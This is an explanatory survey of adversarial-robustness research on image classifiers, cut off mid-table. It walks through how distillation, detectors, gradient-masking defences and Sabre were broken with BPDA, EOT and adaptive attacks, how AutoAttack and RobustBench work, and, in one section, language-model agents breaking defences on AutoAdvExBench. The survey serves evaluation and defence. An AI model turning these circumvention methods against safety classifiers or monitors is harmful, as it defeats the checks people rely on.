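In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tested this defence with an attack that changes a few pixels at a time to produce a chosen wrong label. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which the team took as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

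Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a different explanation. A network trained at T = 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual to offset the division by T. Setting T back to 1 removes the division but leaves the large scores. A normal lead of 5 points over another class becomes 500, far beyond the 40 points at which the slope of cross-entropy rounds to zero.

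The pixel attack can instead use the gradients of the raw scores, which do not vanish. But it then weights all score changes equally, even for classes that have no chance of being predicted, and the larger scores make this flaw worse.

Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing the gradient. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest, so the rescaled network has the same adversarial examples as the distilled one. With this and two smaller changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels, so distillation had not made the network harder to attack.

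In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. This added little evidence of robustness, because the method relies on the gradient of the loss, which distillation had reduced to almost zero. Carlini and Wagner later broke distillation with the attack named after them and with high-confidence adversarial examples transferred from another network. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

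### Ten methods of detecting adversarial examples

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly was hard, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-evaluated ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered attackers who don't know there is a detector, attackers who know its type but not its parameters, and attackers who know everything about it.

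Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. One detector, which examines the network's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version the two researchers could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

Carlini and Wagner evaded a detector they knew about by combining it with the classifier into a single function. This function has an eleventh class, "adversarial", which scores highest whenever the detector flags the input. Any attack that produces one of the ten ordinary labels therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. Against one detector for MNIST, the attack succeeded on every image, and the average L2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

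Another detector worked only because of a quirk in MNIST. It looked for unusual values along directions in which natural images hardly vary. In MNIST, these directions mostly correspond to pixels at the border, which are almost always black in real digits but not in adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

The detector that was hardest to evade uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. It runs the network many times on an image and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then averaged the loss over several copies of the network, each with random parts switched off, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to the images had to be larger. On MNIST their average size was 3.68, large enough that people could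 begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10 they were five times larger than without the detector but still invisible.

Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Attackers could evade all ten, but Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector "not completely broken". Seven of the ten had no public code, so they had to rebuild them, which may have introduced some of the weaknesses they measured. Even an honest adaptive evaluation can go wrong, since a designer who had stopped after the first attempt to evade the dropout detector would have reported a fairly successful defence.

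### Three forms of gradient masking

Some networks learn during training to give misleading gradients, while others have useless gradients because of how the defence is designed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls the second case obfuscated gradients and describes three forms, with a method for overcoming each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that has no useful slope. Suppose it rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classification. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't move. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the real rounding when computing the prediction but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Since rounding returns nearly the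 same image, the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged. If the classifier's slope at 0.5 indicates that a higher value would help the attack, the attacker raises 0.52 step by step. A budget of 8/255 allows an increase to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack became much weaker or useless when it also used the stand-in to compute the prediction.

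Stochastic gradients arise when the defence makes random choices, such as by resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. An attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many choices, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the random parts of the gradients are independent, averaging ten of them reduces the random part to about a third and leaves the common part unchanged.

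Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds an image through a long series of computations, because the slopes of the steps multiply. A hundred steps that each halve the slope reduce it by a factor of about 10³⁰, and a hundred that each double it increase it by the same factor. The attacker can avoid computing gradients through the series by searching only among images that the series would leave unchanged. If g is the series and h is a smooth function for which g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker varies z and computes gradients through h instead of g.

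### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these remedies to defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They examined all nine papers that argued for white-box robustness without a proof, leaving out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, and the other two papers' claims held up.

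The table shows five of the nine, including the two that held up. The CIFAR-10 budgets are in the L-infinity norm, and 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defence | Test | Original accuracy under attack | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
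| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The paper that proposed random resizing dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out by sampling the choices. Their attack produced the wrong label they had chosen for every image, even when success required a wrong answer in all ten random runs.

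Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence, replaces each handwritten digit with a similar one from an image generator. The attack reduced its accuracy to 55%. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual defence did not reproduce those images exactly, which disrupted the attack. Later summaries tend to drop the distinction between partly and fully broken defences. For example, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts all seven as circumvented.

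Adding a masking defence to adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, could make the network less robust than adversarial training alone. A network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which the new attack reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combined network had trained on examples from a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

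Some of the original results already contained a warning. Examples built against another network had reduced that combined defence to 67%, although the white-box attack, which should have been at least as strong, left 80%. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs of masked gradients:

- Single-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
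- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not reveal every case, but many researchers came to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence which adds random noise can pass all five tests even when its apparent robustness comes from masked gradients.

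### Thirteen defences tested with adaptive attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that almost all new defence papers included some kind of adaptive attack by 2020, compared with about a third in 2018 and hardly any in 2017. The researchers wanted to know whether this better testing had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, read each paper and its code for possible weak points, and designed an attack to target them. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

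All thirteen defences were less accurate under attack, or easier to attack, than their designers had reported. Ten either fell to 5% accuracy or less or were about as easy to attack as an undefended model. The other three, listed last in this table, kept some accuracy.

| Defence (all on CIFAR-10) | Original accuracy under attack | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
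| Error-correcting codes spread over several networks | 57% | 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ from one another | 48% | 0% |
| Averaging predictions over mixtures with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class, after a classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Randomly deleting pixels and reconstructing them | not given | 15% |

The remaining accuracy did not always come from the new idea. The defence that mixes images also used adversarial training, and its network scored 42.5% without the mixing and 43.9% with it. For the defence that deletes pixels, the attack got no stronger when the team removed the deletion, which suggests that training had made the underlying network somewhat robust.

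Some defences failed without masking gradients. The networks trained to differ from one another had ordinary gradients, but their designers had attacked them with only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps brought it to 10%, and making three attempts per image brought it to 7%. An attack developed after the defence came out reduced it to zero.

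Other evaluations used a loss that did not match the attacker's goal. One defence has a detector for each class and accepts an image if the detector for its predicted class accepts it. The original attack was designed to fool all the detectors at once, which is much harder than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class separately, trying to fool only the classifier and that class's detector, and kept the best result.

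One defence rejected an image if random noise changed its label too easily or too rarely compared with natural images. Ordinary attacks tend to produce examples that are unusual in one of these ways. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the image under attack until its scores matched those of a natural image from another class. They also averaged over the noise, and the combined attack reduced accuracy to zero.

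Many of the original evaluations had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper. An attack adapted to one defence is a fixed attack when researchers use it on another. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They contacted the designers of all thirteen defences, and twelve groups confirmed the results.

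### Sabre, a defence with four versions

Sabre, which Diallo and Patras presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. According to its paper, the best attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 succeeded on 11% of images, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke four successive versions of Sabre's code, each by changing one line.

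Anyone who knew the five signs of gradient masking could have seen from Sabre's published results, without running any code, that something was wrong. In a companion essay, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), Carlini points to an accuracy of over 60% on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every digit uniformly grey, which holds any classifier to about 10%. On a speech task, Sabre was 84% accurate without an attack and 96% accurate under one. Attacks with 100 steps also did worse than single-step attacks.

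The Sabre paper's comparison with earlier work was also wrong. It reported that attacks on an adversarially trained network succeed over 70% of the time on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The rate is about 11% when the adversarial training is done properly, so the error made Sabre's improvement look much larger.

The first version of the code used BPDA unnecessarily. Sabre's filter already had useful gradients, and BPDA replaced them with worse ones. When Carlini removed BPDA, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and it fell to zero when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to zero.

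The designers responded with a second version that rounded the pixel values first, a step the paper had not mentioned. To keep the gradients usable, they wrote a smooth form of rounding, but a mistake made its slope negative almost everywhere, so gradient attacks moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding step, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. He attacked a network he had trained with the designers' code, because they had not supplied a trained one.

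On MNIST, this second break succeeded only 21% of the time, because Sabre rounded every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, and a change of 0.3 is too small to push them past the midpoint. Researchers had known since 2017 that rounding alone limits the success rate of attacks on MNIST to about 13%, so the rest of Sabre seemed to weaken the defence slightly. When Carlini rounded to tenths instead, the attack succeeded on every digit.

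The third version rounded values to eight levels with no smoothing. Its gradient was exactly zero, so PGD made no progress, and accuracy appeared to be 90% on CIFAR-10. Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack, put it back for the final test, and measured an accuracy of zero. The fourth version removed the rounding again. Running PGD on it raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of the steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

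Carlini's account of the correspondence is heated and gives only one side. The breaks do not depend on it, since anyone can make the same one-line changes to the released code. Reviewers at a leading security conference accepted a result that simple arithmetic rules out. A year earlier, the same conference had accepted another paper with an impossible result, which reported that attacks mostly failed even when they could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

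### Breaks and repeated errors in 2025 and 2026

*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a network by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that appeared to beat the RobustBench leaderboard until adaptive attacks by Zhang and colleagues showed that it was still very vulnerable. The paper also discusses defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Each gradient requires a long computation, which makes these defences slow to attack but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. After an attack broke one such defence, researchers improved it but tested the new version only against that attack.

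*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many robustness tests still use unverified attack code and give different attacks unequal amounts of computation. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness to small changes in images as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

The same mistake has spread to neighbouring fields. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds it in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images, where researchers changed the gradients that attacks depend on and then tested with fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass defences for language models.

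### How the studies chose their defences

A successful attack counts against a defence regardless of why the attackers chose that defence. How they chose matters only when someone uses these results to predict how well other defences will work.

The ICLR study is the best basis for a prediction because it covered every paper at one conference that met its criteria. Seven of the nine papers relied on masked gradients. If those nine were a random sample of similar papers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 40% to 97%. Even 40% would make masking a common problem, but this is a rough estimate from one year and does not apply to defences with proofs.

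The thirteen defences re-evaluated in 2020 can't be used to estimate how often defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked them to illustrate different ideas and took only one where they expected two to fail in the same way. They published the results for every defence they had initially selected, so they did not hide any that resisted. Sabre isn't a representative case either, because its impossible results drew Carlini's attention. Carlini took part in all of these re-evaluations, from distillation to Sabre, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be. However, Uesato and colleagues, a different team using a different attack, found much the same.

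The next defence could still hold up. Adversarial training went through the same tests in 2018 and kept its accuracy, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes it as empirically robust in 2026, though it takes a lot of computation and is limited to the kinds of change used in training. Tramèr and colleagues also accept that some of the ideas behind the defences they broke might help in another form. But the studies justify placing little trust in any new defence supported mainly by a failed attack, especially when its designers ran the attack.

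### Attacks by AI agents

A broader test requires attacking many more defences than a few experts can handle. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether language models can do this work. They searched about 612,000 papers and found 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run, even after a few hours of effort, usually because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 research implementations from 46 papers, and they added 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness.

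An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and has to alter the images within a fixed budget. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy. This standard is looser than in the manual studies, where most broken defences ended with accuracy near zero.

In the March 2025 version, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the research ones (the paper gives the count as 6 in one place and 9 in another). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the research ones. A run cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence.

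The team divided the task into four steps, which shows where the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck. It got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a standard form and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. Old code caused many of the failures. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a software library. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents stepped in useless directions and never found the remedy. A defence may therefore have survived because it was robust, because it was badly documented or because its code was old.

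By July 2025 the results had improved. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the research ones, and that a combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. They had in mind programs that run a fixed set of attacks, whereas an agent can read a defence's code and design an attack for it. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods. If agents become as good at breaking image defences, designers will be able to have one build an adaptive attack before they publish, but if that attack fails, the result will still be only an upper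 bound on robust accuracy.

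## Standard attack benchmarks

Adaptive attacks are the most convincing test of a defence, but each takes an expert's time and no two are alike, so they are a poor way to compare dozens of defences. So many defences had failed that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, considered it very difficult to judge a new one without an independent test. Even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that anyone could run it on any network without tuning it, and proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence.

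### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The first two attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size as they go instead of keeping one throughout. This method, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

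- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not change at that check.

After each halving of the step size, the search returns to the best image found so far. It therefore explores the whole perturbation budget at first, then searches a small region closely.

The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being another word for scores:

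DLR = −(F_y − highest other score) / (F₍₁₎ − F₍₃₎)

Here F₍₁₎ and F₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the top three scores are 10, 8 and 5, and the true class scores 10, the loss is −2/5. If every score were 100 times larger, the predictions and the loss (now −200/500) would be the same. A defence therefore can't weaken this loss just by inflating its scores, as defensive distillation did with cross-entropy. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of DLR against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

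The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's predicted label. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so defences that make gradients useless don't hinder it. It tries up to 5,000 changes to randomly placed squares of the image, keeping each one only if the network's scores show that it helped.

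The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images still classified correctly after the earlier ones. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The next table gives the percentage of robust images that Croce and Hein found for five CIFAR-10 defences, at a budget of 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
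|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Training that controls the decision boundary directly | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

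The three gradient attacks give almost the same results on the adversarially trained network. On the others, at least one attack fails badly while another succeeds. The cross-entropy attack hardly worked against the second defence because nearly all its gradients were zero. Croce and Hein found that dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD effective again. FAB found no adversarial examples for k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Across their main experiments, the DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, whereas each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some network.

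### How far published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, using the designers' own networks where they could get them. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The exception differed from its reported accuracy by 0.03 points, and its designers had run PGD from 180 starting points with 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

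Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, 16 scored within 6 points of their reported figures, a gap that somewhat weak attack settings could explain. The other nine lost between 11 and 40 points. In the worst case, a reported 66.9% fell to 26.93%, so a defence that had seemed far better than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was actually far worse. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not losses this large.

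### RobustBench and its rules

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. The leaderboard ranks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 budget of 0.5, and ImageNet networks at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Separate tables list average accuracy on common corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker. The maintainers run the test themselves. They ask for a public paper and the trained network, and mark an entry as unverified if its designers supply only their own AutoAttack result.

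They admit only networks that meet three conditions:

- The gradients with respect to the image are not zero in general.
- The same image always produces the same output.
- Classifying an image does not involve running an optimisation.

The rules correspond roughly to the three forms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described, and no standard test works well on every network that breaks the rules. The second rule excludes methods that add random noise to prove robustness. Croce and colleagues accepted this exclusion because they thought reliable figures mattered more than covering every kind of defence.

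Since AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, the leaderboard has two safeguards. The first is an automatic warning that an evaluation may be unreliable, which appears if Square Attack, a black-box attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. A black-box attack that beats white-box ones is a known sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues got the idea from the k-winners-take-all network, on which this drop exceeded 10 points. The second safeguard is a column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard ranks models by this column.

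### The CIFAR-10 table as data

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table on RobustBench listed 98 defended networks and one ordinary network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted the same number of defended networks in July, none from after 2024. The defended networks' average accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%. The ordinary network correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images and none under attack.

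The oldest PGD-trained entry, from 2018, scores 44.04%. The best entry from 2019 scores 59.53%, the best from 2020 scores 65.87%, and the best from 2024 scores 73.71%. The record therefore rose by about 22 points in the first two years and by about 8 in the next four. The later entries mostly use larger networks and more training images.

Because every network was tested with the same attacks on the same 10,000 images, the gap of almost 30 points between the oldest and newest of these entries is good evidence of progress. Small differences are much weaker evidence. The 20 entries from rank 38 to 57 all lie between 56.14% and 58.09%, and neighbouring ranks often differ by only a few images.

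Four published defences classify at least 89% of unaltered images correctly, but their accuracy falls below 2% under AutoAttack. Two of them appeared at leading conferences, in papers that reported 32.32% and 15.5% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to 0.28% and 0.26%, respectively.

The leaderboard lists each network's clean accuracy but not what it would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up that figure for 41 of the CIFAR-10 entries whose exact architecture had a published result. The defended networks were 7.92 points less accurate on average.

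### How close AutoAttack comes to the true figure

Stronger combinations of attacks hardly change the measured accuracy of most adversarially trained networks. Xie, Zheng and colleagues ran 17 attacks on ten of the top CIFAR-10 networks in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024). For nine of them, accuracy was only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. The tenth, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, was 0.99 points lower. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that beat AutoAttack on every robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet network in its tests, but the two CIFAR-100 accuracies that RobustBench attributes to it are only 0.01 and 0.06 points below AutoAttack's.

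Most of the 17 attacks are variants of PGD and could miss the same adversarial examples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A proved lower bound on robust accuracy is a better check. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its designers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack's estimate was at most 0.64 percentage points too high. The gap was similarly small for the CIFAR-10 network with a proved lower bound of 32.24%. But the designers of both networks had trained them to make such proofs succeed, so these cases may not be typical.

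On many adversarially trained networks, the two PGD attacks account for nearly all of the benchmark's successful attacks. *MixedNUTS* (2024) reports that FAB and Square Attack rarely succeeded on its robust base networks when both PGD attacks had failed. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found no further adversarial examples on its networks. For such networks, these two attacks serve mainly as a check for masked gradients.

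AutoAttack is also no longer the most efficient standard test. Xie and colleagues combined two attacks and measured slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did on all 29 networks they tried, in a quarter of the time. Croce and colleagues had said they would switch to a better parameter-free attack if one appeared, but the CIFAR-10 table still used AutoAttack in April 2026.

### Defences that beat the standard test

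AutoAttack's accuracy estimate for the k-winners-take-all defence was much too high. Accuracy under attack fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. In this network, a tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, so gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial examples and repeated random search works better. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% with their own attack, but on a different network with the same defence.

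A newer example is MeanSparse, a component inserted into a network after adversarial training. It removes small deviations of the network's internal values from their average. Adding it raised the accuracy of the leaderboard's top network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. However, the gradient is zero within the range that MeanSparse flattens. When attackers ran both PGD attacks with BPDA to get around this, accuracy fell to 73.10% and the entry dropped to second place.

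The same thing happened with every entry of this kind on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards. The table compares each original network with its modified version, using figures from those leaderboards. The neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation.

| Added component | Data | Original network, best known | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, adapted attack |
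|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seemed to make the network more robust under AutoAttack, but a suitable attack brought the modified network's figure below the original's. For the neural ODE block, adding adversarial examples built against the original network was enough to do this. The automatic warning flagged the neural ODE entry but none of the MeanSparse entries. Using the wrong column can therefore reverse a conclusion, as when Bunzel cites the first MeanSparse network's AutoAttack figure of 75.28% to call it the most robust on CIFAR-10.

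In these cases, designers may have fitted their defences to the test. AutoAttack is public and never changes, so a team can run it on many versions of a defence and publish the one with the highest score. This favours versions that merely obstruct AutoAttack, even if nobody intends to deceive. Croce and colleagues worried about this from the start, which is one reason they invite outside attacks.

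The table doesn't show how common the problem is. Only 16 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks have a best known figure below their AutoAttack figure. Twelve of these differ by less than 0.4 points, and the other four are k-winners-take-all, the neural ODE network and the two MeanSparse networks. For the remaining 82, the two figures are identical, either because stronger attacks failed or because nobody submitted one. The large overestimates all come from unusual components, and plain adversarially trained networks show little sign of fitting to the benchmark. A new defence that adds a component and gains a point or two under AutoAttack therefore deserves more suspicion than a plain adversarially trained network.

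### Changes outside the benchmark

Every figure on the leaderboard is measured at one budget in one norm, and some researchers think the main budget, 8/255, is a poor choice. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors recognise almost all of AutoAttack's images at this budget, and concludes that such attacks would seldom succeed in practice. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, unlike the attacks Carlini and Wagner used to evade ten detectors.

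Croce and colleagues warn that a good result does not guarantee safety in a deployed system. Their software guide gives an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained for L-infinity robustness classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across the full collection of corruptions that includes this fog, but the leaderboard's L-infinity ranking would not have revealed the weakness to fog.

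## Controlled experiments with adversarial training

Adversarial training kept its reported accuracy in the 2018 re-evaluations, and plain adversarially trained networks lose little accuracy on RobustBench when someone submits a stronger attack. Researchers can change one part of the method at a time, such as the attack or the number of images, and measure the effect, so they understand this defence better than most. Nearly all these measurements are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

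### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed change can produce:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimisation is training. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this min-max form in the 1930s and 1940s. For a neural network nobody can solve either part exactly, so the algorithm alternates between rough solutions of the two:

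1. Take a batch of training images, often 128.
2. Choose a random starting point within the budget around each image and run PGD against the current network.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights slightly to reduce that loss, then go on to the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several random starts per image, because each image gets a new start on the next pass through the data.

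Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, although an attacker would alter them differently once the weights changed. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact worst case. At the worst allowed image, no small allowed shift raises the loss appreciably, so the attacker's response to a small change in the weights barely affects the loss. Adversarial training meets neither condition, because ReLUs put bends in the loss and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues used the shortcut anyway, and the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

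### Why a low training loss is not a guarantee

If the inner search were exact, a maximum loss below log 2 (about 0.69) would prove that no attack within the budget can change the predicted label. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true class, so a loss below log 2 at every allowed image means that p is always above one half.

But PGD computes the loss at only a few of the allowed images, so the highest loss it finds is at most the true maximum. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. Suppose PGD finds a maximum loss of 0.1 around some image, but an allowed image it never checks has a loss of 3. The network gives the true class a probability of at least 90% at every image PGD checked, but only 5% at the one it missed. Because the weight update doesn't use the missed image, it may not correct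 this error. An update can lower the measured loss either by removing adversarial examples or by reshaping the loss surface so that PGD no longer finds them.

The inner search is exact for a linear classifier. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the worst-case loss of logistic regression as a formula:

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − margin))

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and ε‖w‖₁ is the most that any allowed change can subtract from the margin. Training on this formula lowers the true worst-case loss, not just a lower bound on it.

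Even an exact search would cover only the training images. A CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues reached an average loss of 0.0218 on attacked training images, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the true class, but PGD reduced the network's accuracy on test images to 45.8%.

### One-step and many-step training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with a loss that counted clean images and fast gradient sign examples equally, and they recomputed the adversarial examples as the network's weights changed. At ε = 0.25, the error rate under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%.

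They also trained control networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. These networks still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples when the noise changed every pixel by exactly ε, and 90.4% when the size of the change varied. The adversarially trained network therefore gained its resistance from the direction of the changes, not just from seeing altered digits. However, the researchers tested it only with single-step attacks.

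Mądry and colleagues compared three ways of training the same wide network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under fast gradient sign attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
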